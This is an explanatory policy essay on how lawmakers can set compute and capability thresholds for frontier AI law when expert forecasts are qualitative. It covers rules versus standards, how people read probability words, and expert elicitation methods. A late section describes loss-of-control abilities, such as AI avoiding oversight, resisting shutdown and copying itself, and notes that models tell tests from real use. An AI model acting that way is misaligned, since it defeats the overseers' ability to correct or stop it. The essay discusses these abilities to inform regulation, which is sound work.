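# Numeric Capability and Compute Thresholds for Advanced AI When Expert Forecasts Are Qualitative

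## What a numeric trigger is and why law asks for one

A numeric trigger is a legal device that attaches duties to anything above a stated figure. In the United States, banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra supervision, and children's products may not exceed a set lead content. Since 2023 several governments have used numeric triggers to single out a small class of very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier models. Most of them chose a figure for the amount of computation used to build a model. The experts who advise them mostly describe in words what might go wrong and roughly when.

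California shows how hard it is to derive a numeric threshold from qualitative forecasts. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and asked three research leaders for advice. The resulting working group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes experts who disagreed about when AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control could cause harm, with some saying decades and others saying it could be months. It also quotes OpenAI, whose own tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. A committee could conclude from this evidence that serious danger is plausible within a few years and still not know what threshold to write into law. California's next law, SB 53, set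 the threshold at 10^26 training operations. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for that choice.

### The five parts

A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model, which means running it over very large amounts of data and correcting the numbers a little at a time. The unit for counting the arithmetic involved is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step such as one multiplication. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares the number of FLOP to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

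Training compute is the total number of these operations that went into a model. People easily confuse it with hardware speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car travels and chip speed to the car's speed. A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

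Lawmakers worry about a model's capability, meaning what it can do (find exploitable flaws in software, for instance), and about the harm that may follow. Capability is hard to measure and risk is harder, so lawmakers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they can't observe directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and that nested proxies are especially prone to drift away from the purpose of the rule.

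Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds that value. This definition includes the measure (the quantity), the cut-off (the value) and, in outline, the duties (more scrutiny). A working statute also needs a way of measuring the quantity and a procedure for revision, and these two cause much of the difficulty.

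The final text of SB 1047 had all five parts. It measured both training compute and training cost, with cut-offs of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A newly trained model had to exceed both before safety duties applied. Cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. A state agency could replace the compute figure from January 2027, and the old figure would stand until it did, but only a new statute could change the dollar figure.

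A numeric cut-off is incomplete unless the law also specifies how to measure the quantity. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for counting training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of the main training stage, while the European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so a developer could be under the cut-off by one count and over it by the other. The cut-off also needs updating. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a law that nobody updates may soon stop covering the systems it was meant for.

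### Rules and standards

Lawmakers do not have to use a number. They could require every developer to take reasonable care, and leave a court to decide afterwards what that meant. Legal theorists call a numeric limit a rule and a requirement like reasonable care a standard. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, takes an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: "Speed Limit 55" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard.

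The classic economic treatment, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content in advance, so rules usually cost more to create. A standard leaves that work for later, to the people who must predict what it requires of them and the judge who applies it to what they did. Kaplow adds that where people can find out at little expense what a rule requires of them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

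A little algebra makes the cost side clear. Let a rule cost R to write and r each time somebody applies it, and let a standard cost S and s. If R is larger than S and r is smaller than s, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds (R − S)/(s − r). Say that settling on a defensible number costs $5 million more than writing "reasonable care", and that each application of the vague phrase costs $100,000 more in lawyers and testing. The rule then pays for itself after fifty applications. (These figures are invented.)

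A numeric rule is useful here because many organizations have to ask whether the law covers them, even though only a few companies train models at the frontier. They include university laboratories, start-ups and firms that adapt other people's models. Nearly all of them can tell at a glance whether they reach 10^26 operations, but many would consult a lawyer about whether they pose a "serious risk to security".

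A judge who decides what "reasonable care" means after an engineered pandemic does so too late to be of much use. But whoever writes a rule in advance has only the knowledge available at the time, which in AI is thin, while a judge applying a standard later can draw on everything learned since. This drawback of fixing a number early grows with the speed of the technology.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats how precise a law is and when its content is set as separate questions. A legislature can therefore enact a broad phrase and have an agency supply a precise figure later, but before the regulated parties act. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 worked roughly this way. It described dangerous models in general terms, told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and set a compute figure to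 use in the meantime. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What lawmakers gain from a number, and what they give up

The most often cited benefit of a numeric trigger is advance notice. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether legal duties will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that if a law's scope is unclear, some firms will do more than it requires out of caution, and others will accidentally do too little and incur penalties. A numeric trigger also makes enforcement easier, because an official can check a quantity against a figure without a theory of what makes a model dangerous.

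A numeric trigger also limits the discretion of both agencies and companies. Some critics of flexible definitions fear that an agency free to redraw a law's scope will extend it well beyond what legislators intended, and the Institute for Law & AI proposes periodic reviews and fixed procedures to contain that risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not. A compute figure only partly solves this second problem, because someone still has to check the developer's arithmetic, which may require access to the data centres where the training took place.

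An agency may also have to defend its number in court. Congress told the US Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", a term the statute defined loosely. In 2010 the department announced that the term meant motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court hearing the motor case today might pick whichever definition it found more faithful to the statute. Congress can avoid most of this dispute by writing the figure into the law or expressly telling an agency to set one, but if the figure is in the law, only Congress can change it.

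Lawmakers who use a numeric trigger give up some of the fit between a rule and its purpose. Schauer calls a misfit over-inclusion when the rule covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusion when it misses cases within it. A ban on vehicles in a park is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, because it also keeps out electric cars. The same ban is under-inclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, because people can still carry speakers in by hand.

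The same thing happens with AI models. The four below are invented, and the cut-off is 10^26 FLOP.

| | Could do serious harm | Poses little danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the cut-off** | Model A, 3 × 10^26 FLOP: gives expert help with dangerous pathogens. Correct inclusion. | Model B, 2 × 10^26 FLOP: forecasts the weather. Over-inclusion. |
| **Below the cut-off** | Model C, 4 × 10^25 FLOP: learned from model A's answers and is nearly as good with pathogens. Under-inclusion. | Model D, 10^24 FLOP: summarises office documents. Correct exclusion. |

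Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax because the developer of model B pays for audits and reports that protect nobody. Under-inclusion can defeat a law completely. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set up a royalty scheme for digital tape recorders, which Congress expected to find in every home, but its definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. Digital tape never caught on. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but found that the Act did not cover the device.

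Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error by adding to the other. Lowering it to 3 × 10^25 would cover model C, but also every harmless model between the old line and the new one. Raising it to 2.5 × 10^26 would exempt model B, but also the next dangerous model trained with slightly less compute than that. To reduce both errors, lawmakers need a measure that tracks danger more closely.

The table also simplifies by treating danger as something a model either has or lacks. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously, whereas a threshold sets a discrete boundary. Under the invented law, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has no obligations and one that continues to 1.01 × 10^26 has all of them, though users probably could not tell the two models apart. Whether a model falls just above or just below the line therefore tells us very little about it. This is not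 a reason to abandon numeric thresholds, since speed limits are useful even though a driver at 56 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 54.

The California group sorts possible measures by what they describe: the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself, or its effect on the world. Laws in other fields already use such measures. The limit of 100 parts per million for lead in children's products applies to a property of the product, and the European Union's extra duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users depend on impact. By default, the group advises choosing the measure that matches the purpose of the law. It also considers how early anyone can know the value, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. These practical tests often weigh against the default choice. Test results on a model's abilities exist only after training,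 and user numbers only after release, so neither can trigger a duty about how to choose the training data. Training compute can be known early, but it is a poor guide to risk because it takes no account of how people distribute and use the model. The group concludes that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter.

### Starting scrutiny, requiring safeguards, stopping a release

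How accurate a threshold must be depends on what the law requires of models above it. The lightest requirement is disclosure, such as a duty to register a model or report test results. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registration regimes for frontier models. The case for using compute is strongest for such duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it the most suitable metric currently available for a first filter, while granting that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. If the filter catches a low-risk model by mistake, the developer files paperwork and runs tests, which reveal the mistake. If it misses a dangerous model, nobody examines that model and no later step corrects the error. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many false alarms.

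Requiring safeguards imposes a larger burden. Developers must keep paying for security staff and filters on dangerous questions, and the filters will block some biologists doing legitimate work. But developers can relax safeguards that prove unnecessary, so acting on incomplete evidence is defensible. Anthropic acted on such evidence in May 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The evidence came from what the model could do. The amount of computation used to train it would have been a weak reason to add the protections.

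A number that stops a release has to be much more accurate than one that only prompts further review, because no second stage exists to catch its mistakes. A legal limit on lead works acceptably because lead itself does the damage and a laboratory can measure it. Nothing comparable is true of training compute. If a model is wrongly blocked, everyone who would have used it loses that use, and its developer has a strong reason to sue. If a model is wrongly released, it may do irreversible harm, particularly if the developer has published it for anyone to download.

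Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, which it had set below the "critical capability level" it regards as serious. Passing the alert threshold meant that Google thought a later revision might reach the critical level within months. A false alarm at the lower threshold leads to some extra testing, so Google can set that threshold cautiously.

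## What qualitative expert forecasts say and leave out

Lawmakers who want expert advice on setting a threshold will probably start with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research, but they find "little expert consensus" on which is most likely.

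Knowing that range helps lawmakers avoid writing a law that works only if progress stops or only if it continues. But nobody can derive a figure such as 10^26 from it. Other kinds of expert advice to regulators have similar gaps.

### The kinds of advice regulators get

The range is based on four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built the scenarios from expert interviews, published research and trend lines. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help. If it slows, they are useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, they can do many computer-based professional tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match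 or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and the experts it consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress.

A drafter can run a proposed trigger through all four scenarios. A duty on models that complete month-long projects, for instance, might never apply if progress stalls, and could cover much of the industry if it accelerates. But calculating the trigger's expected benefit requires a probability for each scenario, and giving each one 25% would be the drafter's own invention.

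A regulator can't read a level of risk from a phrase like "cannot rule out", even though **verbal probabilities** look more precise than scenarios. In 2025 several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices build biological weapons. Strictly, this means only that the probability is above zero. What the phrase implies also depends on the quality of the tests, since a weak test rules out very little. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove a system can't do something dangerous, because its performance varies so much with the test examples and the wording of the request. One developer might write "cannot rule out" after months of laboratory trials and another after a short quiz, so a regulator can reasonably respond to the phrase by demanding better tests.

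Experts also **rank** risks by severity, urgency or quality of evidence. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence as robust for harm from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A ranking helps a regulator decide where to send inspectors first, but it doesn't show how large the risks are or how far apart. In an invented example, one panel puts the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack at 10% and of a serious attack on a power grid at 1%, while another panel puts them at 0.02% and 0.01%. Both panels would submit the same ranking, although the first panel's estimates should alarm a legislature far more.

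**Conditional statements** take the form "if this happens, then that follows". Bengio and colleagues expect that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems will by 2030 complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. That rate came from a study with data up to 2025, in which the length of task that systems completed 80% of the time had reached about half an hour and was doubling every seven months. Going from half an hour to sixteen hours takes five doublings, or just under three years at that rate. With a doubling time of four months, it would take twenty months, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the current rate holds.

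Sherman Kent, who worked on the US government's National Intelligence Estimates in the 1950s, admits in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he and his colleagues used conditions to avoid committing themselves. When they could not make an estimate, they would write that something would probably continue "but only if", and then discuss the ifs without estimating them. A rule-writer can make better use of a condition by making it the trigger, so that duties begin when a model can do what the condition describes. The rule-writer then needs a way to test for that capability, but doesn't need to predict when it will arrive.

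Finally, experts list **warning signs**. Bengio and colleagues suggest monitoring how systems perform on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve and whether qualitatively new capabilities appear. A regulator could require developers to report on all of these, but would still have to decide which results are bad enough to require action. The same experts acknowledge that it remains difficult to assess which thresholds would justify mandatory measures for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the absence of a warning sign is only weak evidence of safety.

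### How people read "likely"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were considerably lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

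The agencies had agreed on a phrase but not on the probability it meant. To prevent this, Kent and a colleague drew up a table in which "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and so on down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. Many colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark later surveyed how people understood such terms and, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms.

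The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adopted a table that assigns numbers to probability words. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood these words as the IPCC intended. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the sentence could mean.

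The volunteers saw the sentences in one of four ways. A control group got no explanation, and a second group could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

For the four main terms, only 6% of the control group's ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's. Access to the table raised this to only 13.5%. A quarter of the subjects took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the ranges lowered these medians to 24% and 17%, and reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

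Some of the confusion came from how the sentences were worded. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", which many people would have to read twice. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. This matters for AI policy, where "cannot rule out" and "could not exclude" are stock phrases.

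A much larger study found the same pattern, which matters because a few hundred volunteers from one American university are thin evidence for a general claim. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended. Adding numerical ranges helped in every sample and doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

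Budescu and his colleagues also tried redefining the words to match ordinary usage. They derived new ranges from the American responses and tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40% of readings agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, but most still did not. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) report in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that word lists built from such evidence also did better than the ones American and British intelligence bodies were using.

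A legislature that relies on such words can make a costly mistake. In an example with invented costs, an expert calls a $10 billion disaster "very unlikely", meaning 5%, so the expected loss is $500 million. A legislator who reads the phrase as 33% will calculate $3.3 billion and may approve a $1 billion programme that the expert would consider a waste. Legislators may do better than the members of the public in these experiments, but the professionals on Kent's board had worked on their sentence together and still disagreed about what it meant.

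Kent also noticed that even when a table makes "unlikely" the correct word for a 30% chance, the word will probably make an important danger sound more remote than the writer intends. Many of the risks that concern AI regulators may be of this kind.

### Why AI experts rarely give numbers

Asking experts for a numeric range along with the word helps only if they have a range in mind. Many don't when the subject is AI, and timidity has little to do with it.

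A weather forecaster can give a 70% chance of rain because there are records of thousands of similar days. AI forecasters have no such record, and they can find a historical precedent for almost any forecast. Bengio and colleagues pair each OECD scenario with an older technology. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after a golden age, computer chips improved at a steady rate for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster and faster. An expert who thinks AI resembles aircraft will predict a plateau, and one who thinks it resembles sequencing will predict acceleration, but the precedents don't settle which comparison is right.

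Vague definitions also make forecasts harder to interpret. Budescu and colleagues found that people took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described a vague event (the "most extreme hot nights") than when it described a definite one (a stated rise in sea level). AI forecasts are full of vague events. Two experts who disagree about whether a model will soon give "meaningful help" to a bioterrorist may have different views of the model or may define "meaningful" differently.

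Experts can give numbers when the question is carefully defined. In a pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers asked for the probability that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This suggests that much of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about how capable the systems will become, rather than about what would follow. Even with a shared definition, a law based on the specialists' figure would rest on a probability two and a half times as high as one based on the superforecasters'.

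The probability of harm also depends on what governments and companies do. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI system's deployment setting that affect the risk of losing control of it: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. All three depend partly on policy. An expert who tells a regulator that harm is 30% likely has to make an assumption about how the regulator will respond, and the forecast will look wrong if the regulator responds well.

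Experts also disagree about how AI progress works. Some think current systems mostly memorise and recombine their training data, so more computing power may eventually stop helping. Others expect AI systems to speed up the research that produces their successors. If half of a panel puts the chance of some dangerous capability by 2030 at 2% for the first reason, and the other half puts it at 60% for the second, the average is 31%, which matches nobody's estimate. Formal elicitation methods can record this split, but they can't determine which view is correct.

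Officials may insist on a figure anyway. Kent describes how policymakers flattered his colleagues and threatened to take their business elsewhere until they produced estimates they thought impossible to make. Once they had to compile tables of another country's future nuclear weapons from almost no evidence. They printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated the numbers from the caveats. A statute that adopts an expert's figure normally leaves out the caveats.

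### Why a date cannot fix a compute cut-off

Forecasts of when something will happen seem easier to use than forecasts of how bad it will be. If experts expect dangerous models in a certain year, a drafter might estimate how much compute the largest models will use by then and make that the threshold.

Suppose two experts agree that frontier models will eventually give dangerous help with pathogens, but one expects it in 2026 and the other in 2031. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and by 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If compute multiplies by g each year, two dates d years apart differ in compute by a factor of g^d. With fivefold growth and a five-year disagreement, the factor is 5^5, or 3,125. Starting from 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the earlier date corresponds to a cut-off of 5 × 10^26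 FLOP and the later one to about 1.6 × 10^30.

If the expert who gave the earlier date is right, a cut-off based on the later date would exempt every model for years. The compute gap between the two dates shrinks if growth slows, as it may well do after 2030, but it stays large. A five-year disagreement amounts to a factor of 243 with threefold annual growth, and a factor of 32 even if compute only doubles each year. A tenfold difference between two cut-offs, by contrast, amounts to only about 17 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

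Even small differences in the forecast period matter. Bengio and colleagues say in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth a year produces a 125-fold increase over three years and a 3,125-fold increase over five, so different start and end dates alone could account for the difference.

Even if the two experts agreed on a year, the drafter would still have only an estimate of how much compute the largest models will use that year. A smaller model might have the same dangerous ability, especially as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for it.

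### What a rule-writer can use

Expert descriptions are much more useful for deciding what to measure. Bengio and colleagues, for example, break the abstract idea of losing control of an AI system down into abilities that people can test separately. The system would have to work autonomously for long periods, avoid oversight and keep running when people tried to shut it down. To keep running, it might obtain computing resources and copy itself to new machines. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, two models, since replaced by newer ones, did well on tasks related to obtaining computing resources, but their results on other steps towards copying themselves varied more. A regulator can tell from the description by Bengio and colleagues which tests to request, although it gives no pass mark.

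The breakdown also lets a regulator set duties in stages. Because loss of control would take several of these abilities in combination, the regulator can attach a reporting duty to one that is likely to appear early and keep heavier duties for the combination. Some risks have also appeared sooner than others. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but they had seen the abilities relevant to loss of control only in rudimentary form, mostly in laboratories. Rules on loss of control therefore have to rely more on tests than rules on cyberattacks, which can draw on real incidents.

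Neither order is guaranteed. Language models went abruptly from failing to add large numbers to doing it well once people prompted them to work step by step, and researchers disagree about how often such jumps will occur. Expert assessments also go out of date quickly. The leaders of the international report had to publish an update in October 2025, less than a year after the first edition, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

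Experts can also say whether anyone could undo the harm, often with more confidence than they can say how likely it is. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. If the company publishes the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A regulator can see without a probability that checks on such a model have to come before publication. The same test score could reasonably lead to monitoring for a model that stays on the company's servers and to a delay for one whose weights are about to be published.

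## Turning expert judgement into numbers

To weigh the cost of a duty against the harm it would prevent, a regulator needs a probability. Nobody can calculate one from past records for disasters that have never happened. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such numbers from people who know the subject and combine them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, and medical researchers use it when a disease is so rare that a trial can recruit only a few dozen patients. Several groups have recently tried it on AI.

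### Asking a question that has an answer

Experts can put a probability on "AI will help criminals attack companies" only after someone decides which criminals, which companies and what counts as help. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) began with a specific scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted emails to staff at a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware, gains administrator privileges and steals data or money. The experts still wanted to know how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

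It helps if anybody can check afterwards whether the event happened. They more or less could for "a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028", although people might argue about the cause, but "serious biological misuse" is too vague to check.

The next step is to break the event into a causal chain, because experts often know one link much better than the whole. The chain in the cybercrime story has six links: the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances that the emails, the malware and the theft succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 20 groups make 50 attempts each, the three chances are 40%, 25% and 40%, and a successful attack costs the victim $5 million. Multiplying these gives 40 successful attacks and an expected loss of $200 million a year. If an AI model raised the chance of working malware from 25% to 50%, the loss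 would double. Of these figures, only the 25% comes from the study. The multiplication is valid only if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Errors also multiply, so an analyst who sets all six values 50% too high will get a total about 11 times the correct one.

Experts then estimate each link, starting with a range. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend asking for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best estimate, and finally how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies within the range. People who write down a best guess first tend to stay too close to it when they set the limits. The primer also suggests asking a warm-up question, such as tomorrow's noon temperature, and having two outside specialists check the wording.

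An expert's best estimate can be a poor summary of what they believe. Suppose an expert thinks 20 attacks a year is most likely but could imagine anything from 10 to 150. A common formula for estimating the average of a lopsided range is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Here it gives 40, so an analyst who collected only best estimates would miss half the expected attacks.

Finally, the experts see one another's answers and reasons, discuss them, and estimate again. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, one expert's answer to the easiest question fell from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. Another expert wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a test task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real company's network.

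### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

The Delphi method is the oldest of the usual protocols. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes how experts answer individually, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, for one or more further rounds, before an analyst combines the results. Since nobody has to meet, a Delphi study can be very large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, and for most questions each person rated only the kinds they knew about. One weakness of the method is that a dissenter who sees only a summary of numbers may move towards the middle without learning anything.

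The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that puts a facilitated discussion between two private rounds so that experts can clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept the scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to prevent peer pressure from distorting judgements. The Sheffield framework, by contrast, has experts talk until they reach a consensus. Both the cybercrime pilot and a larger study of AI-assisted cyberattacks described below used IDEA.

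Delphi and IDEA normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly, which is a reason not to weight experts by seniority, even though that would be easier.

The test consists of "seed" questions, which *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes as closely related to the real ones but with answers that the researchers know, or will know before the study ends. For each question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should therefore split 5/45/45/5 among the four intervals over many questions. The calibration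 score C is the p-value of a statistical test of that split. It is near 1 for an expert whose record matches the pattern and near 0 for one whose ranges often miss the true value. The information score I is higher for narrower ranges, since otherwise an expert could do well by making every range very wide.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) sets out the rule that turns these scores into weights:

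weight of an expert = (C × I) / (sum of C × I over all experts who pass)

Experts whose C is below a minimum α get no weight. The analyst tries different values of α, scores each resulting combined panel on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the value that gives the panel the highest C × I.

In an invented example, two experts answer 20 seed questions, for which the ideal split is 1, 9, 9 and 1. Expert A's answers split 1, 8, 10 and 1, giving a calibration score, C, of about 0.97. Expert B's ranges are narrower but miss the truth six times, with a split of 3, 7, 7 and 3, so C is about 0.105. If A's information score is 0.8 and B's is 1.6, multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.776 and 0.168, or weights of 82% and 18%. If A expects one major attack a year and B expects five, the weighted average is 1.7, while a plain average would be 3. B's precision doesn't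 make up for poor calibration. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study that used Cooke's model, explains that calibration dominates because the information score varies more slowly.

The evidence that these weights beat a plain average is weaker than it first looks. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), one influential comparison scored the methods by C × I, the same quantity Cooke's weights use, and did so on the seed questions that had set the weights. For AI, researchers can easily write seed questions about next quarter's test scores, but experts who answer those well may not be good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts necessarily have no track record on the arrival of human-level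 AI. Twenty questions about the same few models also provide much less evidence of an expert's skill than twenty independent tests would.

### How the combination rule changes the answer

Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The table shows the results of combining their answers in three ways, first as given and then with the highest estimate raised from 5% to 20%.

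| Rule | Highest answer 5% | Highest answer 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.6% | 5.35% |
| Median | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Geometric mean | 0.62% | 0.88% |

If the disaster would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll from the same experts' opinions is 1,600 deaths a year using the arithmetic mean and 620 using the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean is the probability lawmakers should use if they think each expert is equally likely to be right and can't tell which one is. But in the first column, one expert's answer accounts for 78% of the mean. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer, even if the expert who gave it knows something the others don't. The geometric mean treats the gap between 0.1% and 1% as equal to the gap between 1% and 10%, which suits rare events, but a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%.

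Experts can disagree widely about AI risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Because the mean is more than three times the median, an agency would do well to decide which it will report as the "expert view" before it sees the answers.

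### The epidemic forecasts

The best-known elicitation on AI and biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it first with no conditions and then in thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of capability. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

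The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% in a scenario where an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

The experts also considered safeguards, but in a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate for that scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from tricking models into giving dangerous answers and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Because the scenarios differ, the 0.4% is not an estimate of the risk that would remain after a model passed the virology test.

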